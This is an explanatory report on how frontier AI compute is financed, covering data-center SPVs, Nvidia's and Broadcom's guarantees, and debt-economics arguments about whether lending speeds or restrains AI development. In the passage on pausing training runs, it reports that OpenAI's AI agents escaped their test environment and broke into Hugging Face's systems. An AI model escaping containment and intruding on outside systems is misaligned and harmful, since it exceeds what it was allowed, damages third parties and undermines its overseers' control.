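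Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders. The guarantee also explains why lenders accepted a thin safety margin. The debt service coverage ratio is about 1.12, so income could fall by only 11% before the vehicle could no longer cover its debt payments. CoreWeave's lenders required a ratio of 1.15 on the loan that Meta's contracts reportedly back, and 1.35 when the customers were weaker. S&P rated Hyperion's bonds A+, although Goldman noted that their 6.58% yield was closer to that of a junk bond.

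Accounts of the deal give totals from $26 billion to $46 billion because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $26 billion | The debt, as Bloomberg reported it before the deal closed |
| About $27 billion | The cost of the buildings and of long-lived power, cooling and network equipment |
| More than $27 billion | The debt at closing |
| About $30 billion | The debt plus about $2.5 billion of equity |
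| About $28 billion | The amount Meta guarantees at the start |
| About $46 billion | The most Meta could lose, as of March 2026 |

The $30 billion figure comes from a news report on the closing, which invest24 republished. The $46 billion figure is the sum of Meta's stake, its rent, its future construction payments and the full guarantee, so it applies to a case in which the campus becomes worthless.

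The debt is as large as the whole construction budget, although the Blue Owl funds are paying only 80% of that budget, or $21.6 billion. The most likely reason is interest. At 6.58%, $27 billion of debt costs about $1.8 billion a year, and rent doesn't start until 2029, so the vehicle probably had to borrow enough to pay its lenders during construction.

None of these totals includes chips. At the prices Van Nieuwerburgh used for a typical campus, $27 billion of buildings and power would support roughly $58 billion of computing equipment. Meta will own the chips at Hyperion outright or finance them through another deal, while a venture it doesn't control owns the building. Because Meta cannot decide on its own how to re-let or sell the campus, accounting rules let it keep the venture's debt off its balance sheet.

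### Anthropic's TPUs

Anthropic's arrangement separates the user of the chips from their owner. In June 2026, Broadcom (2026), which helps Google design its TPU chips, announced a vehicle called the AI XPV Platform, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as its first large investors. The vehicle borrows money, buys racks of TPUs and rents them to Anthropic for five years. The first deal finances more than a gigawatt of compute.

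Broadcom rounds the size of the deal to $35 billion. The research group Epoch AI, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), put it at $34.5 billion and described three tranches, or layers of debt with different rights to be repaid:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Covered by Broadcom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
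| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. As in CoreWeave's loans, the lenders release the money as the equipment arrives, here in about 16 stages. Epoch AI expected them to have released about $24 billion by summer 2027. The amount Broadcom could owe grows at the same pace as the lending, then shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent.

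If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom's backstop takes effect, and Broadcom can either take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. In a sale, the proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. For example, if the vehicle owes $20 billion on the A tranches and $4.5 billion on the B tranche at the time of default, and the racks sell for $12 billion, the A lenders receive all $12 billion plus $8 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders get nothing from the sale.

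The B lenders accepted that risk for 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders receive. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as the upper limit on what Broadcom's promise saves, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders, which would lower their rate even without Broadcom. That is a reasonable limit on the interest savings, but the comparison cannot show whether lenders would have provided all $34.5 billion without Broadcom's promise at any interest rate. They lent only $4.5 billion without it.

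Anthropic's rent has to repay the debt over the five years. At an average interest rate of about 6%, equal annual payments on $34.5 billion come to roughly $8 billion each. Anthropic's annualized revenue was less than $9 billion in November 2025, when it announced the $50 billion building program that this deal serves, and more than $47 billion by May 2026. Lenders agreed to much of the program's debt before that increase.

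### The buildings around the TPUs

The TPUs need data centers, and Anthropic rents those through another chain of companies. At five sites, a developer sets up a project company that borrows, builds the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, a neocloud. Anthropic then rents the space from Fluidstack. Epoch AI counted $15.2 billion of loans across the five:

| Site | Developer | Computing capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
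|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

Van Nieuwerburgh's prices come to about $13 million per megawatt for a building and its power. If River Bend and Meridian Arc had similar costs, lenders financed nearly all of both projects, but the projects may have cost more.

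Google backs Fluidstack's rent payments on terms that vary by site. At Lake Mariner, if Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a termination fee that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Google's backing for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund the building's completion. This delay may be one reason the loan's interest rate is 7.75% despite Google's support.

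If Anthropic stopped paying, that would directly trigger Broadcom's backstop on the racks. Fluidstack would still owe rent on the buildings, and Google would have to act only if Fluidstack failed to pay, though Fluidstack would probably struggle to pay for long without Anthropic's money. The Lake Mariner lease runs for ten years, with options to extend, while the TPU lease runs for five, so the building would need new chips or a new tenant halfway through.

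Broadcom plans to use the platform to provide more than 20 gigawatts of compute by 2028 for frontier developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the price of the first deal, that would require up to $690 billion.

### The vehicle behind Colossus 2

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, rents chips for its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis. In October 2025, press reports described a plan for an SPV that would raise about $20 billion, buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to xAI for five years. Up to $12.5 billion would be debt and about $7.5 billion equity, including as much as $2 billion from Nvidia. The lenders' collateral would be the chips, and they would have no claim on xAI as a whole.

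In January 2026, Apollo announced that its funds would lead a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a vehicle managed by Valor Equity Partners, a longtime backer of Musk's companies. Nvidia has invested in the vehicle, which was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. The subsidiary pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance as well as rent.

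The reported xAI plan had no equivalent of Broadcom's backstop. If xAI stopped paying, the SPV would have to rent the GPUs to others or sell them, and the investors holding the $7.5 billion of equity would take the first losses. Nvidia, one of those investors, would risk only the roughly $2 billion it had put in, compared with up to $29 billion for Broadcom.

The lenders therefore rely on the rent and the equity cushion. If investors wanted a 10% return on the full $20 billion and expected the chips to be worth nothing after five years, xAI would have to pay about $5.3 billion a year. The rent would be lower if investors expected the chips to keep some value, but the investors would bear the loss if the chips did not.

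### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced its largest guarantee, for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI will rent it for 20 years, according to Nvidia's announcement and later filing, although an Axios report, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, gives ten. The first part will have 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia can choose to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

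Nvidia has promised to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults. Universal Asset Owners (2026), a briefing for large investors, reports that OpenAI's insolvency or failure to pay would trigger the guarantee. Nvidia explained in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that the guarantee covers defined parts of the rent and power bills, plus a set amount of residual value. The guarantee, which Nvidia calls support for "land, power and shell" (the shell is the building without its computers), does not cover the chips.

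Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion and takes effect in parts. Each part starts when OpenAI's lease on one of nine data centers begins, the first probably in 2028, and shrinks over 20 years as OpenAI pays. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

Buildings and power for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $55 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. Nvidia's guarantee is capped at nearly twice that because it covers part of 20 years of rent and electricity, not just the construction loans. SB Energy still has to raise the construction money, and the guarantee should make that easier.

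Nvidia's promise shrank from the roughly $250 billion it was considering in July to less than $120 billion in mid-August and then $105 billion, according to Hong (2026) in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. When the July figure came out, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% in that day's trading.

In November Colette Kress, the finance chief who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's ouster, clarified that OpenAI gets the guarantee only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia would owe nothing under the guarantee for an announced campus that never gets that far.

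In return, the Ohio site will hold only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of chips there could mean about 1.5 million GPUs and $150–200 billion of revenue. OpenAI still has to pay for those chips from its own funds or through another lease or loan.

### When Nvidia rents its own chips

Nvidia also supports neoclouds by promising to be their customer. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a $6.3 billion order under which Nvidia must, until April 2032, buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. The same month, the press reported that Nvidia would rent 18,000 of its own GPUs from Lambda for about $1.5 billion. Nvidia owns shares in both companies.

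By August 2026 these promises had become a standard part of its business. Nvidia listed several kinds in a quarterly filing, besides the Ohio guarantee:

| Type of promise | Amount | What Nvidia agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | Pay for capacity at neoclouds, usually for six years, unless they find a better-paying customer |
| Cloud service agreements | $29 billion | Rent capacity for its own research |
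| Leases for third parties | $20 billion | Sign data center leases of about 15 years, then pass them on |
| Neocloud lease guarantees | $3.5 billion | Cover the rent if a neocloud defaults |

The AI cloud agreements work like insurance against falling rents. Suppose Nvidia has promised a neocloud $2.00 an hour for each of 10,000 GPUs. While the market rent is $2.35, the neocloud rents to other customers and Nvidia owes nothing. If the market rent drops to $1.70, as it did in October 2025, the neocloud can keep Nvidia as its customer and earn about $26 million a year more than it would at the market rate. The neocloud's lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit for that minimum income. In exchange, Nvidia gets a share of the neocloud's revenue from other customers if certain criteria are met.

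Under the third-party leases, Nvidia is the tenant until it finds someone to take over. If it finds no one, it owes the rent on an empty data center.

Cloud customers can make the same kind of promise. At the end of March 2026, Meta had a contingent obligation to buy up to $14.7 billion of capacity over five years from a cloud company, less whatever that company sells to others.

Estimates of Nvidia's total exposure differ according to what they count. In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared the company to a central bank for its customers. In the August filing, the Ohio guarantee, the neocloud lease guarantees and the two kinds of cloud agreement add up to $173.5 billion, which is close to that figure. If The Information counted this way, most of the total is for OpenAI's campus rather than for neoclouds.

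Nvidia's guarantees alone could reach $118 billion, and it had paid nothing under them by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Ohio accounts for $105 billion of that total and other partners for about $13 billion, up from $3.5 billion in July. Kress said Nvidia would remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

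The August plan with six financial firms could be larger than all of these. Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR would each set up a platform to finance AI infrastructure, together raising more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. Nvidia described the partnerships as subject to definitive agreements, so the $500 billion is a target. The firms would decide for themselves which projects to back. Nvidia may guarantee part of the residual value of some projects, which could bring it closer to guaranteeing the resale value of its own chips, something it avoided in Ohio.

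A regulatory decision made such plans easier. Rules passed after the 2008 financial crisis usually require companies that package loans for sale to investors to keep some of the risk. According to Hong, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in July 2026 that these rules don't apply to certain data center debt.

### Why suppliers take the risk

Like Van Nieuwerburgh, Nvidia points out that frontier developers lack the credit to finance so much compute themselves. They can get around this by renting from a hyperscaler or by getting a supplier's guarantee. The supplier pays only if the developer defaults, and it profits if the project goes ahead. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so the $150–200 billion of revenue it expects from the first generation of chips in Ohio would bring in $112–150 billion of gross profit, more than the $105 billion it could owe at most under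 the guarantee.

The calculation overstates the benefit, though. Nvidia said in its August filing that it faced supply constraints, so it might have sold many of the same chips to other customers without guaranteeing anything. The clearer benefit of the guarantee is a site that competitors can't use for 20 years. OpenAI has other options, since it is one of the developers Broadcom hopes to supply through its platform. Broadcom's motive is similar to Nvidia's. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, described the Anthropic backstop as a risky move that followed similar earlier deals.

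Suppliers are also better placed than banks to handle a default. Nvidia says it could find another tenant for the Ohio campus among its cloud, corporate and AI customers, and Broadcom could take over Anthropic's lease and look for another TPU customer. Both plans work best if only one customer is in trouble.

### Does the money go in a circle?

Critics call these deals circular financing because, in their view, suppliers use their own money or credit to help customers buy from them, then report the sales as evidence of demand. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) noted in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that financing the infrastructure around its chips helps Nvidia drive demand for them.

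The companies in the Ohio deal have overlapping interests. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the landlord, and OpenAI, the tenant, owns shares in SB Energy. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, guarantees part of its rent, and will be the building's only chip supplier. Google similarly owns shares in Anthropic, supports the rent on Anthropic's data centers, and earns money from Anthropic's use of TPUs.

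Huang denied on X in August that this was circular financing, writing that "OpenAI will pay the lease," as Axios reported. He was right that the guarantee moves no money unless OpenAI defaults, and that OpenAI's payments go to SB Energy. But critics question whether OpenAI could have rented the campus and filled it with Nvidia chips without Nvidia's credit, and by Nvidia's own account, developers like OpenAI often couldn't.

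The charge of circular financing best fits the AI cloud agreements, in which Nvidia sells a neocloud its chips and then promises to buy back the compute they produce. Equity investments come next, since an AI company can spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had $99 billion of equity investments in July 2026, but that figure includes large gains in the value of shares it already held, and not all of the companies are customers. A guarantee that Nvidia never has to honor creates no circular flow of money.

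The most important factor is whether customers outside this circle of companies pay for AI. If they do, a supplier's guarantee mainly brings forward construction that those customers would eventually have paid for. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $47 billion was almost six times the roughly $8 billion a year it needs for the TPU vehicle, though it has many other costs, including other compute contracts. Its customers are mostly businesses and individuals with no stake in Broadcom or Google. OpenAI is harder to judge because its annualized revenue was about $25 billion in February 2026 and the rent in Ohio does not begin until 2028.

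During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, the network equipment maker Lucent lent customers money to buy its products and lost billions when those customers failed. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about as much as the ceiling on all its guarantees, and the guarantees would reach that ceiling only over several years.

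Nvidia's exposure is riskier than that comparison suggests, because a slump that made OpenAI default would probably also cut Nvidia's chip sales. Data centers brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, so it might have to pay on its guarantee just as its main source of cash was shrinking. Google, by contrast, could pay Fluidstack's rent out of its advertising business.

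## The view that borrowing makes AI developers harder to stop

Nvidia, Broadcom and Google have promised to cover payments that AI companies might miss, and lenders have committed tens of billions of dollars relying on such promises. Some researchers and politicians think that having this much money at stake will make it harder for anyone to slow AI development.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the claim most directly. They point to the compute agreements that Anthropic signed in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years, and write that this "capital bets on speed." They argue that nobody can take back the part already built and that investors have priced the rest on the same bet. They conclude that capital "will not let the companies slow down either."

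In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If Rosenbacke and colleagues are right, the companies' finances could prevent the slowdown their leaders say they want.

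Borrowing could make AI developers harder to stop in three ways. Fixed payments force them to keep revenue growing, which requires competitive models. Limited liability makes risky choices more attractive to owners. Guarantors, lenders and governments also gain their own reasons to keep the spending going.

### Bills that only growth can pay

Anthropic described the first kind of pressure in its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, writing that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash that its commitments require. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that the company owes much of what it has committed to spend no matter how little compute it uses, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future service,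 compared with Anthropic's compute commitments of as much as $750 billion.

Customers who pay by usage can switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. If he is right, falling behind for a few months is already enough to slow a developer's revenue growth.

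AI developers' largest bills are still to come. According to Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule*, developers generally start paying under take-or-pay contracts when the supplier delivers the capacity, and a gigawatt-scale site takes 24 to 36 months to build. A developer that ordered such a site in late 2026 might get its first bill in late 2028 or in 2029. If its revenue stopped growing in 2027, its costs would keep rising for another two years.

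Shareholders also want growth, and much of the money behind frontier developers came from selling shares. Debt adds pressure because payments are due on agreed dates, and a lender or supplier who isn't paid on time can enforce the contract, whereas shareholders in a slow-growing company are left with less valuable shares.

### Does repayment depend on faster automation?

In *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch*, Judge, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, cites an estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that the hyperscalers' roughly $750 billion of spending in 2026 must eventually bring in about $1.5 trillion from customers. Judge thinks the chips are effectively unusable after three to five years. On that schedule, the 2026 spending needs $300–500 billion of revenue a year, and the next year's spending needs its own revenue on top. He also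 cites a calculation by the consulting firm Bain that meeting demand for compute by 2030 would take about $2 trillion of new annual revenue.

Some critics infer that the investment can only pay off if AI soon replaces a great deal of human work. Sarah Myers West, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that the industry's success depends on displacing and devaluing jobs. She expects the public to bear the losses whether or not there is a crash (West 2026, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). Judge similarly sees a choice between financial instability and an unprecedented shock to employment.

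A rough calculation illustrates the worry. If businesses bought AI only to replace workers who cost $100,000 a year, and paid AI companies half of what they saved, $2 trillion of annual revenue would mean replacing 40 million workers. This overstates the job losses, because businesses also buy AI to do more work with the same staff, and consumers buy it for themselves. But revenue from these other uses would have to be very large to change the estimate much.

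West and Judge describe what repayment would require, which does not by itself show that debt will make developers automate work faster. Herrera (2026) supplies a possible link in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, arguing that actual productivity gains either sustain or undermine the expectations behind further investment. Those gains have been mixed. West told the committee that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that nearly 40% of companies in a Bain survey had cut costs by much less than they expected. Developers could respond by releasing models that replace more work, as the argument predicts, but their customers could also spend less, leaving developers with less money to race with.

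### Why a borrower may prefer to gamble

Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) how debt can make an owner take risks that are bad for the company as a whole. Limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they put in. If a gamble succeeds, they keep everything above the debt, and if it fails, the lenders bear part of the loss.

Suppose a company can race ahead, after which it will be worth 200 or 20 with equal odds, or slow down and be worth a sure 120. Racing is worth 110 on average, so an owner without debt slows down. Now suppose the company owes 100:

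| Choice | Owner gets | Lender gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Race and succeed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Race and fail | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Race, on average | 50 | 60 | 110 |

The indebted owner chooses to race because racing gains the owner 30 on average. It costs the lender 40 on average, so the two together are 10 worse off. The owner prefers racing once the debt passes 40, the level at which both options are worth 80 to the owner.

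Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to anticipate the owner's incentive to race. A lender who expects a race will lend only 60 in return for a promise to repay 100. The owner therefore bears the cost of that incentive, and would do better with a contract that ruled out racing.

A guarantee weakens this check. If lenders expect the government to repay them, they will lend the full 100, and taxpayers will pay 80 whenever the race fails. Racing is then worth 150 on average to the owner and lender together, compared with 120 for slowing. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, similarly suggested that AI companies and investors may be gambling on a rescue like those of 2008, and urged Congress to rule one out. Nvidia's and Broadcom's guarantees protect lenders in much the same way, except that the guarantors are private companies that choose the risk and can ask for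 something in return.

Debt can also change how companies compete. In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986), James Brander and Tracy Lewis studied two rivals that borrow first and then decide how much to produce. In their model, an indebted owner plans only for the good outcomes, because in the bad ones the lenders get everything anyway.

For example, say that companies A and B earn a profit on each unit of 18 minus their combined output in a strong market, and 12 minus their combined output in a weak one. The two markets are equally likely. A company without debt plans for the average. A company that owes 20 can't repay in a weak market, so its owner plans only for a strong one. The average profits below include the lenders' share:

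| Who borrows | Output of A and B | Average profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 |
| Only A | 7 and 4 | 28 and 16 |
| Both | 6 and 6 | 18 and 18 |

If only A borrows, B expects A to produce more and cuts back, so A earns more. But B can borrow too, and then both produce more and earn less than they would have without debt. The argument depends on extra output being worth more in good times than in bad. Brander and Lewis showed that debt makes a company less aggressive when the opposite is true. Extra compute probably earns most when demand is strong, so AI seems to meet the condition. The four biggest spenders have increased their capital spending together, which looks like the last row of the table, but rising demand would have produced the same pattern without any debt.

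### How well the example fits AI developers

The racing example assumes that owners ignore their reputation and care only about their own payoff, that lenders cannot object after they have lent, and that slowing down is safe.

The assumption about lenders is fairly accurate, because loan terms like CoreWeave's cover payments, not training. A frontier developer often owes rent to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) and has no direct contract with the SPV's lenders.

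Reputation is a bigger problem for the example. Frontier developers constantly need new money and new suppliers, and a default would make both harder to find. If a default cost the owner more than 60 in lost future business, on top of the stake in the company, the owner would slow down, because a half chance of losing that much outweighs the gain of 30 from racing.

Owners may also care about more than money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will elect most of its directors, and the founders will hold just over half the votes on most other matters. Few companies are better protected from investors who want speed, but Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down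 on its own.

The example also works only if the debt is large, since the owner slows down when the company owes less than 40. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it looks more like the owner without debt, unless its compute commitments count as debt. Those commitments are a milder burden than a loan of the same size because the company gets compute for its money. The gambling argument fits heavily indebted neoclouds better, but they don't decide how fast frontier models advance.

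Finally, slowing down isn't safe if a rival keeps going. In the example, a company that expected to be worth less than 110 after slowing down would race even with no debt. Economists can explain a race in AI without mentioning loans. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the harm that each company's risk-taking does to others, and the contest for the prize. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the leaders who called for pacing said none of them could slow down alone, and Amodei also mentioned the perceived need to keep a lead over China. For a company acting alone, competition is therefore a better-supported explanation than debt, though debt may add to the pressure.

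### Who else wants the spending to continue

Nvidia has good reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, because both its Ohio guarantee and its chip sales are at stake. Ordinary lenders who expect full repayment gain nothing from further expansion, and the lender in the racing example would much rather the company slowed down. The shared interest in more spending is therefore strongest among the guarantors that sell the chips.

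Governments may also come to have an interest in AI developers' survival. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI investment, though Sam Altman, its chief executive, quickly disowned the idea. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that a developer benefits from seeming too important to fail even if no rescue ever comes. Its deals with other companies and foreign governments create allies who would lobby for its survival, and politicians thinking of withdrawing their support have to weigh the risk of a stock market crash.

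David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, has made the economic case against stopping. In November 2025 he said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, though Asianet Newsable reported that he still opposed any bailout. In May 2026 he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2026), based on an estimate that AI had produced 75% of economic growth in the first quarter. But that is a share of growth, which is far smaller than the economy itself. If the economy was growing by 2% a year, losing AI's contribution would cut growth to 0.5%.

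West thinks a bailout has arguably already begun in the form of subsidies, such as a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers, and the use of federal land for new data centers. These subsidies help the industry build, but the government might offer them even if every data center were paid for in cash. West adds that New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have money in a Blue Owl fund that helped finance Meta's Hyperion campus, so retired teachers and officials may also have an interest in AI spending.

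Leicht himself doubts that a bailout would happen. He argues that AI companies employ few people, and that most of OpenAI's staff live in California, which matters little in national elections. Other companies could use the data centers if a developer failed. AI is also unpopular, so voters might punish a government for a bailout. These are good reasons to doubt a bailout, but weaker evidence that a government would order a slowdown that might cause a crash.

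### Stopping a training run and stopping the spending

Developers can pause a training run, but a short pause doesn't change what they owe under a take-or-pay contract. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits on their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

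People who think money makes AI harder to stop are mostly concerned with the pressure to keep buying chips and to keep releasing models that customers will pay for. Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on the pace of development over years, and Judge and Schiff on the scale of investment. None of them argues that a lender would prevent a developer from halting a particular run.

In the short term, fixed payments could even give developers a reason to slow down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers slow down by moving compute from research on more capable models to other uses, including safety research and serving customers. In its illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. If customers bought the extra service, the developer would earn more from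 the same chips. Anthropic has plenty of compute to move, since Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers.

This would work only while customers wanted more of the existing models, and Anthropic doesn't expect that to last if rivals move ahead. According to Mowshowitz, the company says it will lose to competitors unless it "closes the loop", meaning AI takes over the work of improving AI. The hardware may not suit the change either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning that it may be left with leased infrastructure that poorly suits its needs if they change.

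Fixed payments push developers to release stronger models mainly because developers fear losing customers to a faster rival. A slowdown that bound every developer at once would remove that fear, and developers could earn revenue for some time from the models they already had. But suppliers would still deliver the chips and buildings ordered in 2025 and 2026, and payments would start coming due in 2028 and 2029 whatever the developers had agreed about training.

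## The view that lenders restrain developers or hardly affect training

Lenders can also slow a borrower down, because they decide whether to lend, how much and at what price. A company that needs their money may spend more carefully than one with plenty of its own. Other observers doubt that finance matters much in either direction, and think developers would train models just as fast however they paid for the chips. Both views could be right, because lenders could limit how much hardware a company builds but have almost no influence over what the company runs on it.

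### How debt can make managers careful

Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) made a case for debt, ten years after he and Meckling explained why indebted owners gamble. He argued that managers like their companies to grow because growth brings them more power and usually more pay, so a company with more cash than good projects is likely to spend the surplus on bad ones. Loan payments remove that surplus from managers' control, and lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay.

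His main example was the American oil industry. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 largest firms. They kept spending heavily on exploration, although estimated returns ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. Takeovers and the threat of them then left the companies with heavy debt, and they cut exploration and returned large sums to shareholders.

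Jensen had in mind companies that borrow and pay the money out to shareholders, which leaves managers with debt payments and no extra money to spend. A neocloud borrows to buy chips, so its managers have more to spend. He also expected debt to matter less for fast-growing companies that have profitable projects and no spare cash, which describes neoclouds well. But such companies have to keep returning to investors for money, and investors can examine the managers and their plans each time.

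The conditions on each draw from CoreWeave's loans prevent the company from borrowing to build a cluster with no customers. But the lenders check whether the customer will pay, so a customer planning a dangerous training run would pass as easily as one answering questions from a bank's customers.

Jensen pointed out that companies avoid this scrutiny when they pay for projects out of their own earnings. His argument therefore applied least to the hyperscalers when they built data centers from profits, and it applies more now that three of the four biggest spend more than their businesses bring in.

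### Why an indebted company may turn down good projects

Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, described a company that refuses a good investment because too much of the gain would go to its lenders. Economists now call this debt overhang. Owners without debt should invest whenever the result is worth more than it costs. If the company already owes money and has no other way to repay it, its owners gain only if

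value of the investment > cost of the investment + existing debt

Suppose a neocloud owes 30 from an earlier failed project and can now build a cluster for 100. The cluster will be worth 160 in a strong market or 80 in a weak one, with equal odds. Its average value is 120, so it is worth building. But if the owners pay the whole cost, the old lenders take the first 30 of its value, and the owners get back 90 on average for their 100.

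An SPV can change the owners' decision. Say that the SPV borrows 80 from new lenders, who have the first claim on the cluster, and the owners put in the other 20 (ignoring interest):

| How the neocloud pays | Owners put in | Owners get, strong or weak market | Owners' average gain | Old lenders get, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' money only | 100 | 130 or 50 | −10 | 30 |
| SPV loan of 80 | 20 | 50 or 0 | +5 | 15 |

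With the SPV loan, the owners build. The new lenders get their 80 back whether the market is strong or weak, while the old lenders get nothing if it is weak. Debt overhang therefore restrains GPU deals less than it restrains ordinary corporate investment, because GPU deals usually give new lenders a first claim on the new chips. Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds are in much the same position as the old lenders.

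Myers also noted that overhang disappears if the old debt falls due before the company must decide on the new investment. GPU loans often last about five years, so a neocloud will face decisions about newer chips while it still owes money on the old ones. Monthly repayments reduce the problem over the life of the loan.

He found an exception that matters more for frontier developers. If a project is much riskier than the rest of the company, owners may go ahead with it even when it is worth less than it costs, because lenders bear part of the loss. A very large training run is a risky project, so an indebted developer may be more tempted to gamble on it than to turn it down. Overhang would more plausibly reduce spending that makes a company safer, such as better security, since lenders share the benefit of avoiding a disaster. If so, debt could restrain spending that advocates of a slowdown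 would not want cut.

### What lenders did in 2026

Lenders' attitudes changed a great deal during 2026. One example is QTS, a data center operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone. In April, QTS sold its first public investment-grade bond, tied to a Microsoft data center, at a yield 1.375 percentage points above US Treasuries. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that this was about a quarter of a point less than the banks had first suggested.

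In October QTS tried to raise $800 million privately, but in November it settled for about $300 million. Some investors refused the price, and others had already lent QTS as much as they were willing to. Blackstone didn't want to offer a higher rate because investors would then have expected more on its other debts too, according to 金融界. QTS sold $100 million of the debt as seven-year notes paying about 2.45 percentage points over the benchmark, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Similar notes had paid 1.60 points over the benchmark a year earlier, as New Project Media's *QTS nets USD 1.7bn private placement with four banks* reported at the time.

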